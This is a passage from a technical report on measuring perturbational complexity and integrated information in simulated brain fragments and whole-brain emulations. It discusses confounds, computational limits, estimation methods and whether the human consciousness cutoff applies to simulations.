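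These are recordings of ongoing activity, with no pulse and no PCI. Colombo and colleagues infer only provisionally that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced, and acknowledge that people sometimes have experiences while their brains produce slow waves. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, also concluded that the isolated hemisphere was less conscious. But Colombo and colleagues describe another scanning study that found the hemisphere's networks largely preserved and proposed that the hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", with its own dreams. They doubt this, because the same networks can persist in coma and under anaesthesia. The tissue was also diseased before the operation, although the earlier recordings partly control for that.

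Even a large brain fragment can produce slow waves. Half a human cortex can spend years in a sleep-like state while the other half is awake. A faithful simulation of an isolated hemisphere would probably also be in a sleep-like state and have a low PCI.

### What the missing input does

Cortex cut out of a brain loses both the excitatory signals that other areas send it and the arousal chemicals that keep adaptation weak. Cutting a fragment out of a simulation also removes the excitatory signals, but it leaves the adaptation current at whatever value the team set.

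In *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity*, Cattani, Galluzzi and colleagues (2023) varied outside input and adaptation separately in a model of a local circuit. Destexhe and colleagues reproduce the resulting map, which comes from simulations of about 9,000 spiking neurons. With plenty of input and little adaptation, the circuit fires irregularly, as in an awake brain. With plenty of input and strong adaptation, it produces slow waves. With little input and strong adaptation, it fires at a low rate, which roughly corresponds to very deep anaesthesia. Removing input can therefore change how a circuit fires even if its neurons and connections stay the same.

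A circuit's ongoing activity doesn't always show how close the circuit is to slow waves. The model fired in a similarly irregular way at two levels of adaptation, but when Cattani and colleagues gave it a 2-millisecond pulse, it fell silent only at the higher level. A fragment with normal firing rates may therefore still have a collapsed response and a low PCI.

Researchers usually replace missing input by sending random spikes into every neuron, which can restore the waking regime. Measuring PCI at many levels of background input, and reporting the whole curve, shows whether a low score comes from the fragment or from the level chosen. In slices, drugs that replaced part of what cutting had removed raised the score by nearly 80% without restoring any connections.

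Random spikes can't replace feedback, though. In an intact brain, the pulse changes activity in other regions, and some of those changes affect the stimulated area in turn. Destexhe and colleagues describe recordings from electrodes inside the brains of eight people with epilepsy. When the patients were awake, neurons close to the stimulating electrode fell silent after the pulse, much as they do in sleep. Yet the activity there stayed locked to the pulse for about half a second, probably because signals came back from parts of the brain that had stayed active. An isolated fragment receives no such signals, so its PCI may be lower than the same neurons would show in an intact brain, even with realistic background input.

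This makes a rise in the first fragment's score ambiguous when the team attaches a second fragment. The two could be exchanging signals, or the second may only be supplying input that lifts the first out of slow waves. To tell these apart, the team can record the second fragment's spikes while no pulse is given, disconnect it, and play the recording into the first. The playback provides nearly the same input but can't react to a pulse. If PCI stays high with the playback, the rise came from the extra input, whereas a drop means the live exchange was contributing.

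### A simulated slice

Barbero-Castillo and colleagues also simulated their slices and computed PCI on the simulation. It has 2,500 neurons on a square grid, 80% of them excitatory. Each neuron connects only to near neighbours and receives random excitatory spikes at an average of 500 per second. The neuron models are fairly detailed, with separate equations for more than half a dozen kinds of ion channel. The simulation represents a generic patch of cortex, not a particular one, so it is a brain fragment only in a very loose sense, but it does model individual neurons.

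The researchers placed 20 virtual electrodes over the grid, each summing the currents around 49 neurons, and processed the signals as they had those from the living slices. In slow waves, the simulated slice scored 0.08, compared with 0.103 for the living slices. To produce a wake-like state, they switched off a potassium leak current, which mimics the effect of the arousal chemicals. The score rose to 0.14, compared with 0.141 for the living slices. The researchers used ten versions of the network, with different noise, wiring and neuron properties, so the match doesn't depend on a single random network.

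Weakening fast inhibition lowered the score in the simulation too. In slow waves, it dropped to 0.05 with a fifth of the inhibition removed. In the awake-like state, it fell gradually to 0.08. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues also increased inhibition, which they hadn't done in the dish, and concluded that complexity peaks near the normal level of inhibition. Their results support the drop with less inhibition, but they don't show complexity falling below its starting level with more. The score was 0.10 with 20% more inhibition and 0.09 with 90% more, no lower than the starting score of 0.08.

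The pulse is the weakest part of the design. In the living slices, the current entered at one point, but in the simulation it went into all 2,500 neurons, so activity didn't have to spread. If the researchers had cut every connection, each neuron would still have responded, and any differences between the neurons would have produced some pattern. The scores show that the index can separate two regimes in this network, but they are weak evidence of how far one part affects another. Stimulating a single corner would be a better test and no harder to run.

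Larger simulations already produce suitable data. Destexhe and colleagues describe a layered model of a patch of cortex 4 millimetres square, with neurons at realistic density. Its builders gave it a brief, local input from a simulated thalamus and recorded the spikes as activity spread outwards. Researchers could binarise such a record directly.

In a very large model, a local pulse may produce a matrix that is almost all zeros. Suppose a team stimulates a few neurons in a model of the fly brain, which has about 140,000, and 500 of them respond. If every neuron has its own row, at most 0.4% of the entries can be ones. The minimum entropy that the Moscow group used corresponds to about 1% ones, so the team would have to report "no response" however complex the activity among the 500. Giving each brain region or cell type a single row would work better. A fly model includes every brain region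 but lacks input from the body.

### When one extra spike changes everything

Twin runs, in which a team repeats a simulation with the same random numbers and adds only the pulse, are harder to interpret in a spiking network than they look. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, started detailed simulations of a cortical circuit from identical conditions and tracked each neuron's voltage. Any source of noise made the runs diverge, and so did a disturbance too small to make a neuron fire. The runs eventually differed by about the same amount whatever had started the divergence. Random variation at the synapses mainly affected how quickly they diverged.

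Suppose the team marks a one wherever a neuron fires in one twin but not the other. Once the runs have diverged completely, they differ as much as two runs with unrelated noise. If each neuron fires in 5% of the time steps, the twins will differ in about 9.5% of them, scattered almost at random. This pattern scores about 1 even if the pulse added only a single spike, and a randomly wired network would score as high as a cortical one.

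The difference between twins shows which neurons the pulse can reach, because an extra spike in one neuron can't alter any other if the connections are cut. It doesn't show whether the effects have any organisation. It can also be misleading about reach if all neurons draw from one stream of random numbers, since an extra spike may use up a number and change the noise for every neuron. Each neuron and synapse should have its own stream. The team can check this by cutting every connection and confirming that the twins differ only in the stimulated neurons.

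Averaging the responses over many random seeds before binarising them removes most of this scatter. The kainate slices show the same effect with the noise of living tissue, since their neurons were active after every pulse but their scores stayed low.

A chaotic circuit can still score high by this method. In their fuller study, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte and colleagues found that the same simulated circuit could produce spikes reliable to the millisecond during chaotic activity. In the earlier work, input from the thalamus was enough to make spike timing reliable, although some variation remained. A pulse that reaches many neurons at once is therefore more likely to have repeatable effects than one extra spike.

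Twins are best for measuring the early response, and plain averaging is better for the rest. Just after the pulse, the two runs still share most of their noise, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. After they have diverged, subtraction adds the noise of the second run to that of the first. A team with enough computing time for 300 runs could simulate 150 pairs or 300 separate pulses. Late in the response, the average of the pairs would contain twice as much noise as the average of the separate pulses, provided the activity before the pulse gives an accurate baseline.

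Twins also need a different threshold. They are identical before the pulse, so a bootstrap on that period fails, just as it does on a silent fragment. The team can instead run sham pairs that differ only by a tiny nudge to the voltage of one randomly chosen neuron. These pairs also diverge, but with no consistent pattern. Averaging as many sham pairs as real pairs shows how large a difference chaos alone can leave, and the real response has to exceed that.

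The number of seeds a team needs depends on what it puts in each row. Over 150 runs, a neuron that fires once per second will produce an average of 0.75 spikes in each 5-millisecond step, far too few to detect a change. A group of 49 such neurons, the size Barbero-Castillo and colleagues used for their electrodes, would produce about 37. If the neurons fire independently, that count varies by about 6 by chance, so the team could reliably detect a 50% rise. Correlated firing would require more runs. Larger groups need fewer runs but hide any differences among their neurons.

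## Estimating integration directly

PCI measures integration only indirectly, through the variety of the activity that a pulse sets off. Phi, the central quantity in integrated information theory, and its related estimates instead compare the whole system with its parts. Nobody can calculate the exact phi of a realistic fragment, and the estimates often disagree. A team can still use some of them to tell whether two joined fragments affect each other.

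### Phi from a system's rules

Giulio Tononi and his collaborators start from features they think every experience has, such as being a single whole and being one definite experience out of many possible ones. They designed phi as the physical counterpart of these features. Calculating it requires the system's current state and its transition rules, which give the probability of each possible next state for each possible present state. In version 3 of the theory, the calculation goes roughly like this.

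1. For each subset of the units, work out how far its current state narrows down the system's possible previous and next states. Beforehand, all states count as equally likely.
2. Repeat this with connections cut, in every permitted way, and find the cut that changes the result least. If even that cut changes something, the subset does something as a whole that its parts don't do separately.
3. Cut the whole system in two and see how much the full set of results changes. Phi is the change made by the least damaging cut.
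4. Do all this for every choice of which units belong to the system, and keep the choice with the highest phi.

The least damaging cut matters because a system can have two tightly connected parts with no connections between them. Two unconnected fragments, taken as one system, have a phi of zero, however active each one is.

Phi depends heavily on which state the system is in. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* gives exact values for networks of three logic gates, each connected to the other two. In a network with one OR, one AND and one XOR gate, phi ranges from 0.25 to 1.917, depending only on which gates are on. Phi also depends on the type of gate. Averaged over all states, it is 3.0 for three XOR gates and 0.28 for three AND gates wired the same way. A team that compared assembly stages by exact phi would therefore have to average over many states, and a rise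 in the average could come from changes in what the units do as well as from new connections.

Inactive units can also contribute to phi. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, discuss a grid of inactive logic gates whose phi grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They argue that, under the theory, such a grid would have only an empty, unchanging experience, so a high phi shouldn't count as a lot of consciousness. A silent fragment could in principle have a high phi even though a recording of its spontaneous activity would show nothing.

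Barrett and colleagues also point out two reasons why nobody has computed phi on a real physical system. Phi is undefined when the next state depends on anything besides the present state. It is also undefined for continuous quantities such as a neuron's voltage, because "all states equally likely" has no meaning over an unlimited range.

A simulation has one problem or the other, depending on what the team treats as its state. The simulator's complete state, including signals still travelling between neurons, determines the odds of the next state, but it consists largely of continuous voltages and currents. If the team records only which neurons fired, the states are discrete, but the next one no longer depends only on the present one, because whether a neuron fires next depends on its voltage, which isn't recorded.

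Kearney (2026) derives the central quantities of version 3 of the theory from a more general principle in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, partly to extend the theory to other kinds of dynamics. For now, a team can calculate exact phi only for simplified units. Even then, the result describes the simulated rules, whereas the theory applies to the hardware that runs them.

### The cost of finding the weakest split

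A system of n elements can be split in two in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. Each element can go on either side, which gives 2^n arrangements. Swapping the sides gives the same split, so we halve this number, then subtract one for the arrangement that leaves a side empty. Ten elements have 511 splits, 20 have 524,287 and 30 have 536,870,911. The 68 regions in some of the whole-brain models have about 1.5 × 10^20, which would take about 4,700 years to check at a billion splits per second.

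Including splits into more than two parts makes the search even longer. According to Toker and Sommer's *Information integration in large brain networks* (2019), there are 2,047 ways to divide twelve elements into two parts, but 4,213,597 ways to divide them into any number of parts. Most researchers therefore consider only two-way splits.

Exact phi takes far more computation than one such search, because it repeats the search for every subset. In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report that the computing time for n on/off elements is proportional to n × 53^n. If ten elements took a minute, twelve would take more than two days. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements, unless one makes special assumptions about the system.

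### Estimates from recorded activity

*Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) introduced two measures that need only a recording, because earlier versions of phi applied only to discrete systems without memory. Exact phi depends on which states could have led to the present one, whereas estimates from recordings depend on which states usually did. These estimates leave out anything the system could do but didn't do during the recording, so they can change when the activity changes, even if the wiring stays the same.

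Barrett and colleagues call these measures proxies and object to the word "approximations". An approximation has a limit on its error, and nobody can set that limit for a quantity that isn't defined for a brain.

The estimates are calculated from mutual information, written I(A; B), which the study of cultured neurons also used. It is measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Whole-minus-sum phi takes the information that the system's past gives about its present and subtracts what each part's past gives about that part's present:

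phi = I(past of whole; present of whole) − Σ I(past of part; present of part)

The system's phi is the value for its weakest split. Uneven splits tend to look weak merely because one part is small, so many researchers divide each split's value by the entropy of its smaller part before choosing the weakest. They then report the undivided phi for that split.

Neural complexity, the measure that rose so sharply in the cultures after carbachol, compares parts of the system at the same moment:

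neural complexity = Σ over sizes k of the average of I(group of k units; all the others)

The measure uses averages, so a random sample of splits is enough. Colombi and colleagues took 100 random splits at each of six sizes, out of more than 10^17 possible splits. Sampling would not work for whole-minus-sum phi, which depends on the weakest split, because a sample can easily miss that split.

Causal density needs no splits at all. For each ordered pair of units, it measures how much the first unit's past improves a prediction of the second, beyond what the pasts of the second unit and all other units already provide. This quantity is called transfer entropy, and causal density is its average over all pairs:

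causal density = Σ I(past of i; present of j | past of all units except i) / (n(n − 1))

### A network of two nodes

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compare six measures in *Measuring Integrated Information*, starting with a two-node network small enough to work out by hand. At each step, each node's new value is 0.4 times its own previous value, plus 0.4 times the other node's previous value, plus random noise with a variance of 1.

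Because the noise is Gaussian, the information that a node's past gives about its present depends only on r, the correlation between its successive values. This information equals −½ ln(1 − r²) nats. If the two nodes receive independent noise, r is 0.588, and each node's past gives 0.212 nats about its present, for a total of 0.425 nats.

For the whole network, we compare the joint spread of the two signals with that of the unpredictable noise, measuring each by the determinant of its covariance matrix. The determinant is 2.778 for the signals and 1 for the noise, so the whole network's predictive information is ½ ln(2.778) = 0.511 nats. Subtracting the parts' total of 0.425 nats gives a whole-minus-sum phi of 0.086 nats.

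If the noise in the two nodes has a correlation of 0.9, as it might when both receive similar outside input, the whole still predicts 0.511 nats of its own future, because both determinants shrink by the same factor. But r rises to 0.785, so each node predicts 0.479 nats of its own future. The parts add up to 0.958 nats, and phi is −0.447.

Phi is negative here because the nodes have become near-copies of each other, so they predict mostly the same thing and the subtraction counts it twice. A positive phi shows that the whole predicts something that the separate parts don't, but a zero or negative phi doesn't rule this out, because overlap between the parts can cancel a real effect.

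Later measures avoid negative values in different ways:

- Stochastic interaction measures how much uncertainty about the past increases when one looks at the parts separately.
- Integrated synergy subtracts only what the parts can tell about the whole's future without being combined.
- Decoder-based phi, which Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, measures how much worse one recovers the past with a decoder that ignores links between the parts.
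- Geometric phi finds the closest model in which nothing passes between the parts, though their noise may still be correlated, and measures how far the real system is from it.

In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) lists hundreds of ways to define phi and finds that only a handful meet some basic requirements.

The table gives each formula's value for the two nodes, in nats. In the last column, the nodes are no longer linked, but they still share noise and each still depends on its own past. A measure of what passes between the nodes should be zero in that column.

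| Measure | Linked, independent noise | Linked, shared noise | Unlinked, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum phi | 0.086 | −0.447 | 0 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.861 | 0.830 |
| Neural complexity | 0.125 | 1.309 | 0.830 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.193 | 0.016 | 0.087 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Geometric phi | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0 |

Stochastic interaction and neural complexity are high for two nodes that share an input but have no effect on each other. With shared noise, stochastic interaction exceeds the predictive information of the whole linked network, which is 0.511 nats.

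Integrated synergy fails in the last column for a different reason. The version Mediano and colleagues use for Gaussian signals subtracts only the information from the more informative of the two parts. When each node carries information about its own past, the formula wrongly counts the second node's information as something the two produce jointly.

Causal density is correctly zero when there are no links, but shared noise nearly hides the links that exist, because when two nodes are almost copies, one adds little to predictions of the other. Geometric phi does best here. Mediano and colleagues are less enthusiastic about it because it mostly follows the strength of the links, and they want a measure that falls when parts lose their independence. A team that only wants to know whether anything crosses a join can reasonably prefer geometric phi.

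Causal density is an average over ordered pairs of units, so it can fall when the system grows. Suppose two fragments of ten units each have a causal density of 0.1. If the team analyses them together before linking them, causal density drops to 0.047, because 200 of the 380 ordered pairs have one unit in each fragment and contribute nothing. The first links might not make up for that drop. Neural complexity has the reverse problem, staying high for two unlinked fragments because nearly every random split cuts through both. The team should separately report the average transfer entropy between the fragments, which is zero before they are linked.

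### Comparisons on larger networks

Mediano and colleagues then compared the measures on six networks of eight nodes. They scaled the connections so that the slowest-fading disturbance kept 90% of its size at each step. Four of the six measures were highest for a ring in which each node affects only the next. All six were lowest for the fully connected network. In that network, the nodes were strongly correlated and scaling had left each connection weak.

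The ranking of the networks also depended on the overall strength of the connections. When disturbances kept only half their size, two networks that earlier researchers had designed for high whole-minus-sum phi did rank highest, ahead of the ring.

In random networks of fixed overall strength, most measures peaked at an intermediate number of connections. If a team adds connections and weakens the existing ones to keep activity stable, its estimate could therefore fall. The team should record any such rescaling with the score.

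Mediano and colleagues conclude that decoder-based phi, integrated synergy and causal density best reflect a balance of integration and independence, while whole-minus-sum phi behaves erratically. They used linear networks with Gaussian noise, so the ranking may not hold for spiking neurons. Integrated synergy also has the fault listed in the last column of the table, which arises even in a linear network.

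No two of these measures agreed in every test, but that doesn't show how well each one matches exact phi. Nilsen and colleagues tested this on 2,032 random networks of three to six on/off units, which are small enough for exact phi to be calculated. They ran every network from each of its possible states, then compared its highest exact phi in any state with the score calculated from the record of its activity.

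| Score | Rank correlation with highest exact phi |
|---|---|
| Number of reachable states | 0.83 |
| Decoder-based phi | 0.82 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.72 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.54 |
| Mutual information between parts | 0.31 |

These correlations are partly due to easy cases. Many networks had a phi of exactly 0, because they contained no loops, or exactly 1, usually because they were simple rings. Without these networks, the first three correlations fell to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.62. None of the scores from recordings tracked how phi changed from state to state.

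For the measures in the first three rows, networks with low scores reliably had low phi, but networks with high scores had anything from low to high phi. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the scores could be used to rule out high phi and to compare groups of networks, but are unreliable for a single network. This last limitation matters because a team usually has only one network to assess.

Lempel-Ziv complexity also had an unusually easy test, since these networks contained no noise for it to confuse with interaction.

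Exact phi and causal density also differ when connections run only one way. If a team connects a simulated thalamus to a cortical fragment but adds no connections back, the exact phi of the combined system is zero, because cutting the system in the return direction removes no connections and changes nothing. Causal density should still rise. If the team wants to treat a rise in the estimate as evidence of integration in the theory's sense, it needs to check for influence in both directions.

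### Faster searches

Toker and Sommer replace the search through all splits with spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups in a network. They correlate the units' activity over time, use spectral clustering to divide the units into two groups with weak correlations between them, and calculate geometric phi across that division. This takes minutes for networks where searching all splits would take longer than the age of the universe.

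In networks of 14 to 16 simulated oscillators, where researchers could check every split, spectral clustering could find the weakest one. For networks of 50 to 300 oscillators, the researchers created a known answer by cutting the network in half, and the method found good approximations to it. A network with a clean cut is the easiest case, though. The method works less directly when two groups share an input, because their activity will be correlated even if no signals pass between them.

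The Queyranne algorithm, a rival method, finds the split with the lowest phi when phi isn't divided by entropy. That split often separates a single unit from all the rest. The result is correct, but a team can learn little from it about whether its fragments are connected.

Other shortcuts consider only splits that cut off one unit at a time. In the small networks of Nilsen and colleagues, this gave almost exactly the right phi, with a correlation above 0.99. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* proposes a substitute for phi that perturbs one unit at a time and measures how compressible the other units' activity is, so the number of splits grows only linearly with the number of units. This measure ranks networks of three to five gates much as average phi does.

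The main danger of a search limited to cutting off single units is that it would find integration where there is none. In a system of two large, unconnected fragments, every unit is still connected to its neighbours, so cutting off any one unit makes a difference. Systems of five or six units are too small to reveal this problem.

A team that builds in stages can usually avoid searching for the weakest split, because it knows where it joined the fragments and can calculate geometric phi for that split at each stage. The result measures integration across the join, but it is only an upper limit on the system's geometric phi because the weakest split may be elsewhere.

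### An index with a threshold for consciousness

In *Beyond the brain*, Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) combine phi and a measure of complexity in a ratio, their Attribution Consciousness Index. They computed it on 500 simulated resting-state runs of a 76-region brain model in The Virtual Brain, selecting the regions with the lowest entropy, and on 1,921 runs of an artificial neural network. They go much further than estimating integration, and claim that an index above 10 means a probability of more than 90% that consciousness will emerge.

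The 90% figure seems to come only from converting odds of 10 to 1 into a probability of 10/11, or 91%. That conversion is valid only if the index is the odds of consciousness, so that among systems scoring 10, ten are conscious for every one that isn't. To show this, researchers would need systems they already know to be conscious or not. Nobody knows whether any of the simulated runs was conscious, so researchers can't use them to calibrate the index, however many there are.

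The other results don't establish a link between the scores and consciousness either. The scores followed a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, which can be used to estimate how unusual a score is among the runs. But an unusual score doesn't necessarily mean that the system is conscious. Scores from the artificial network accounted for 38.4% of the variation in those from the brain model, but two systems can produce similar scores without either having experiences.

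Escolà-Gascón and colleagues say that the index measures whether conditions are ready to sustain subjective experience, not the experience itself. The threshold needs evidence for that claim too. A team that wants to try the index should report phi and complexity separately, because a fall in the denominator alone can raise the ratio.

### Ten, a thousand and a million neurons

The team can compute exact phi for about ten neurons at most, and only if it replaces each neuron with an on/off unit whose next state depends on the present states of the others. The resulting phi belongs to the replacement network. When estimating phi from recordings, the team can quickly check all 511 ways of splitting ten neurons into two groups, but it may not have enough data.

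Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 joint states, so there are about a million possible pairs of one state and the next. An hour of simulated time in 5-millisecond steps contains only 720,000 such pairs. With so little data, some states seem to predict the next one only by chance. This inflates the estimated predictability of the whole more than that of the parts, because the whole has far more possible states. Whole-minus-sum phi therefore comes out too high.

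To estimate this error, the team can use a time-shifted surrogate, as for Lempel-Ziv complexity, but shift all the units of one part by the same amount. Phi should then be zero, so any phi that remains is an estimate of the error.

Exact phi cannot be computed for a thousand neurons, because they have about 10^301 joint states. Formulas for Gaussian (bell-curve) signals need only the correlations between neurons, and an hour of recording is more than enough to estimate a thousand-by-thousand correlation matrix. However, a neuron that fires once a second is silent in nearly every 5-millisecond time step, so its signal is far from Gaussian. Longer time steps bring the signal closer to Gaussian, but they can blur fast interactions.

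For a million neurons, the table of correlations would have a trillion entries and take up about 8 terabytes. The calculation would also need at least a million time steps, or about 83 minutes of simulated time at 5 milliseconds per step. At the speed of the human-scale run at Fudan University, simulating that would take a week. So the team has to combine the neurons into populations, perhaps a hundred groups of 10,000, and use each group's average activity.

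### What grouping does to the result

Suppose two fragments have 100 neurons each. At each step, each neuron's new value is 0.4 times the average of its own fragment, plus 0.4 times the average of the other, plus its own independent noise. The two averages then behave like the two linked nodes with independent noise, so whole-minus-sum phi across the join is 0.086. Recording all 200 neurons individually gives the same value for that split, so grouping them here makes the calculation much smaller without changing the result.

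If the team instead averages only ten neurons from each fragment, phi drops to about 0.008. With a single neuron from each, it is about 0.0001. The connections haven't changed, but each neuron's own noise hides the weak common signal, and averaging over more neurons removes more of that noise. A team that averages larger groups as the simulation grows may therefore see phi rise without any new integration.

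Grouping can also hide real connections. If one fragment excites half the neurons in another and inhibits the other half equally, the second fragment's average doesn't change, and the estimate can be zero. Separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons won't necessarily help, because the cancelling effects may fall on neurons of the same type. Each group also needs to stay on one side of a join, because an average across the join would mix the two signals the team wants to compare.

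A group's average activity doesn't show which neurons were active, and what happens next may depend on that. The group's earlier averages may help predict its future, so the grouped system has a memory even if the underlying one doesn't. Barrett and colleagues' argument implies that exact phi would then be undefined for the groups, although estimates from recordings would still give a number.

The theory's rule for choosing groups is to use whichever grouping gives the highest value. The same rule applies to the time step and the definition of each unit's states. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has investigated how to search all possible groupings.

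The time step can matter as much as the groups. In the linked two-node network with independent noise, predicting two steps ahead instead of one lowers phi from 0.086 to 0.013. Toker and Sommer chose the interval that gave the highest average value for each system they studied. A team comparing assembly stages should calculate phi at the same several intervals and group sizes for every stage, and publish all the values. If phi rises at only one combination of interval and group size, the choice of scale may be the cause.

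## Whether the human threshold holds for a simulation

The human cutoff of 0.31 applies to a simulated fragment only if the fragment's PCI is on the clinical scale and PCI correlates with experience in simulations as it does in people. Better engineering could probably put the fragment's PCI on the clinical scale. The second condition is harder to establish because it depends on what consciousness is.

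### Scores that share a name

Researchers use the name PCI, or something close to it, for numbers that can't be compared.

| Score | Values | What 0.31 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical PCI, people | About 0.1 to 0.3 unconscious, 0.3 to 0.7 conscious | The cutoff |
| PCI-ST, mice | 16.5 under isoflurane, 45.5 awake | Almost no response |
| Ratio of Breyton and colleagues, simulated brain | About 1 to 5 | The pulse removed more than two-thirds of the complexity |
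| PCI-ST version of Stikvoort and colleagues, simulated brains | 116 for unresponsive patients, 130 for healthy controls | Almost no response |

The cutoff applies only to the first row. Models of unresponsive patients score several hundred times higher than it. On the ratio scale, even a model in which the pulse has no effect scores about 1, which is above the cutoff. The midpoint between the two mouse averages is 31, but its resemblance to the human cutoff of 0.31 is a coincidence, since the mouse averages would change with fewer electrodes or a longer recording.

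A team could try to convert its model's scores to the human scale. If the model scored 20 in a sleep-like state and 60 in a wake-like one, the team could match these to the human averages of 0.24 and 0.55 and interpolate between them, so a score of 40 would become about 0.40. But to do this, the team must first decide which state counts as waking, which is what it wanted the score to show.

Higher complexity does not always accompany waking. *Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity--weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (2025) uses a complexity measure that is low for both pure noise and perfect order. When the researchers moved a whole-brain model towards sleep by increasing adaptation, this measure rose while entropy fell. A team reading a report that complexity increased therefore needs to know which measure was used.

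Simulation scores are easiest to misread when they are calculated with the clinical formula and fall in the clinical range. Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, compared two versions of a simulated brain with 998 nodes, one with the simulator's default settings and one with settings the researchers had tuned. They gave each version 200 brief pulses at the top of the right hemisphere, towards the back, and used a bootstrap to find the significant responses, much as clinicians do. The tuned version scored 0.54 and the default version scored 0.39.

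In the default version, the response stayed close to the stimulated nodes and soon died out. A sleeping person with that kind of response scores about 0.2, but the default version scored 0.39, the average for minimally conscious patients. Applying the human cutoff would therefore classify both versions as conscious. Gaglioti and colleagues consider an absolute comparison with published PCI values unreliable, because those values depend heavily on how clinicians record the signals and estimate the sources. They compare only the difference between their two versions with the difference between healthy people and people with reduced consciousness.

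### Restoring the clinical scale

To put a simulation's score on the clinical scale, a team would have to simulate the measurement as well as the brain. The team would calculate the voltages that the simulated currents produce at the scalp, add realistic noise, and process the result exactly as a hospital processes a patient's recording.

*PerBrain*, the protocol of a study that follows brain-injured patients over time, has much the same steps as the studies behind the cutoff. A team can copy nearly all of them in a simulation. One step it can't copy is playing noise through earphones to mask the click of the coil, but a simulated brain without ears can't hear the click.

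Nobody seems to have put a simulation through the whole clinical procedure unchanged. Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *COALIA*, came closest. They simulated 66 cortical regions and a thalamus, surrounded by a model of the skull and scalp. They calculated the signal at 257 electrodes and estimated the sources from it. After a pulse to the right motor cortex, the model scored 0.52 in its wake-like state and 0.19 in its sleep-like state. The human recordings they used for comparison scored 0.51 and 0.23. The model's scores are also within Casali's ranges for people awake and in deep sleep.

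The impressive match is probably partly luck, because the last steps differ from the clinical ones. Bensaid and colleagues used 30 pulses, a fifth of the usual minimum. They also set the threshold so that the highest 20% of values always became ones. If the pulse had no effect, the ones would mark the peaks of the background noise, and the score could be very high. Their description also doesn't make clear whether the final matrix came from the estimated sources or directly from the simulated regions.

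None of this would be hard to fix. The model simulates a minute of brain activity in about a minute on an ordinary computer, so 150 pulses at two-second intervals would take five or six minutes. A convincing test would use a model built from one person's scans. The team would publish the model's PCI for wakefulness and sleep before clinicians measured that person's PCI.

Restoring the scale may be impossible for a fragment. Scalp electrodes mainly pick up activity that is synchronized across several square centimetres of cortex. A simulated column is less than a millimetre across, so its signal would be lost in the noise, and the correct clinical result would be "no response" whatever the column was doing. A team could move the electrodes to the surface of the column, as researchers do with slices, but the score would no longer be on the clinical scale. In slices, even the wake-like state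 scores below 0.2. The cutoff could therefore become usable only after the team has assembled a large part of a brain, which would make it a late first warning.

### Tuning for a high score

A high PCI is weaker evidence if researchers chose the model's settings to produce it. Response complexity was one of the features Gaglioti and colleagues tuned for. They tripled the coupling between nodes and used other settings that an earlier study had adjusted until the responses resembled those of awake people. The PCI of 0.54 shows that the equations can produce such a response and that the tuning worked. It would be circular to cite it as evidence that the model is like a waking brain, since the researchers made it like one in this respect.

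The same goes for the model's main rhythm, which is close to 12 Hz, as in a resting person, because Gaglioti and colleagues slowed the model down until it was. Features that nobody tuned for are better evidence. For example, in the tuned version, the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the back of the brain, tended to lead the others, as it does in recordings from people. The researchers treat tuning as a first step, before fitting the model to a particular dataset and then testing it on independent data.

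Circularity can also be indirect. Bensaid and colleagues adjusted their model to reproduce ordinary brain rhythms and don't mention PCI as a target. But they made the wake-like state by strengthening the connections between cortical regions and weakening those with the thalamus. A pulse spreads further when the connections that carry it are stronger, so part of the difference between the PCI values of 0.52 and 0.19 comes from how they set up the model.

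Du and Huang (2025), in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, avoided this problem by fitting their model only to activity without a pulse. They trained networks of 128 units on recordings from one monkey's cortex while it was awake, under anaesthesia and recovering. They then gave every unit a tiny push and measured how much the average activity changed. The networks trained on the anaesthetised recordings responded slightly less. Because the training data contained no pushes, this result is a prediction of how the monkey's brain would respond to stimulation, which Du and Huang did not test.

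A team can keep the evidence independent by choosing its settings from anatomy and spontaneous activity and fixing them before it measures PCI. If it instead searches many settings for the highest score, it learns what the fragment is capable of, which is useful for comparing assembly stages, but not what the fragment does in ordinary runs. Tuning can also lower the score, so a team that had promised to stop at some score could stay below it by turning up the adaptation current.

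### What the calibration covers

Suppose a team solves all of these problems and its emulation, with settings chosen in advance, scores 0.5 on the clinical scale. That score would be strong evidence of consciousness in a person, but *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (Veit and Browning, 2026) describes two reasons why it might not be strong evidence in anything else.

The indicator validity problem arises because researchers develop indicators by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in humans, but then want to use them to tell conscious beings from things that are never conscious. A person in deep sleep is unconscious but has a brain that can support experience, whereas a thermostat presumably never has experiences. An indicator can work for one of these contrasts and fail for the other. For example, open eyes distinguish waking people from sleeping ones fairly well, but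 they don't help determine whether a doll is conscious.

PCI is a much better sign of consciousness than open eyes, but it was calibrated using the same kind of contrast. Everyone in the reference group had been conscious at some time, so the data don't show what score to expect from something that has never been conscious.

The other reason is the extrapolation problem, the difficulty of applying an indicator developed in humans or other organisms to artificial systems. Everyone in the calibration had a brain made of living cells, in a body, with a history of growing up. If the link between PCI and experience depends on one of these, we couldn't tell from the data, because nobody in the sample lacked it, and testing more people wouldn't help. The review *Consciousness and complexity* found 182 original studies that measured consciousness with complexity and related measures, after excluding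 those based only on models or animals, but nearly all of that evidence is about living human brains.

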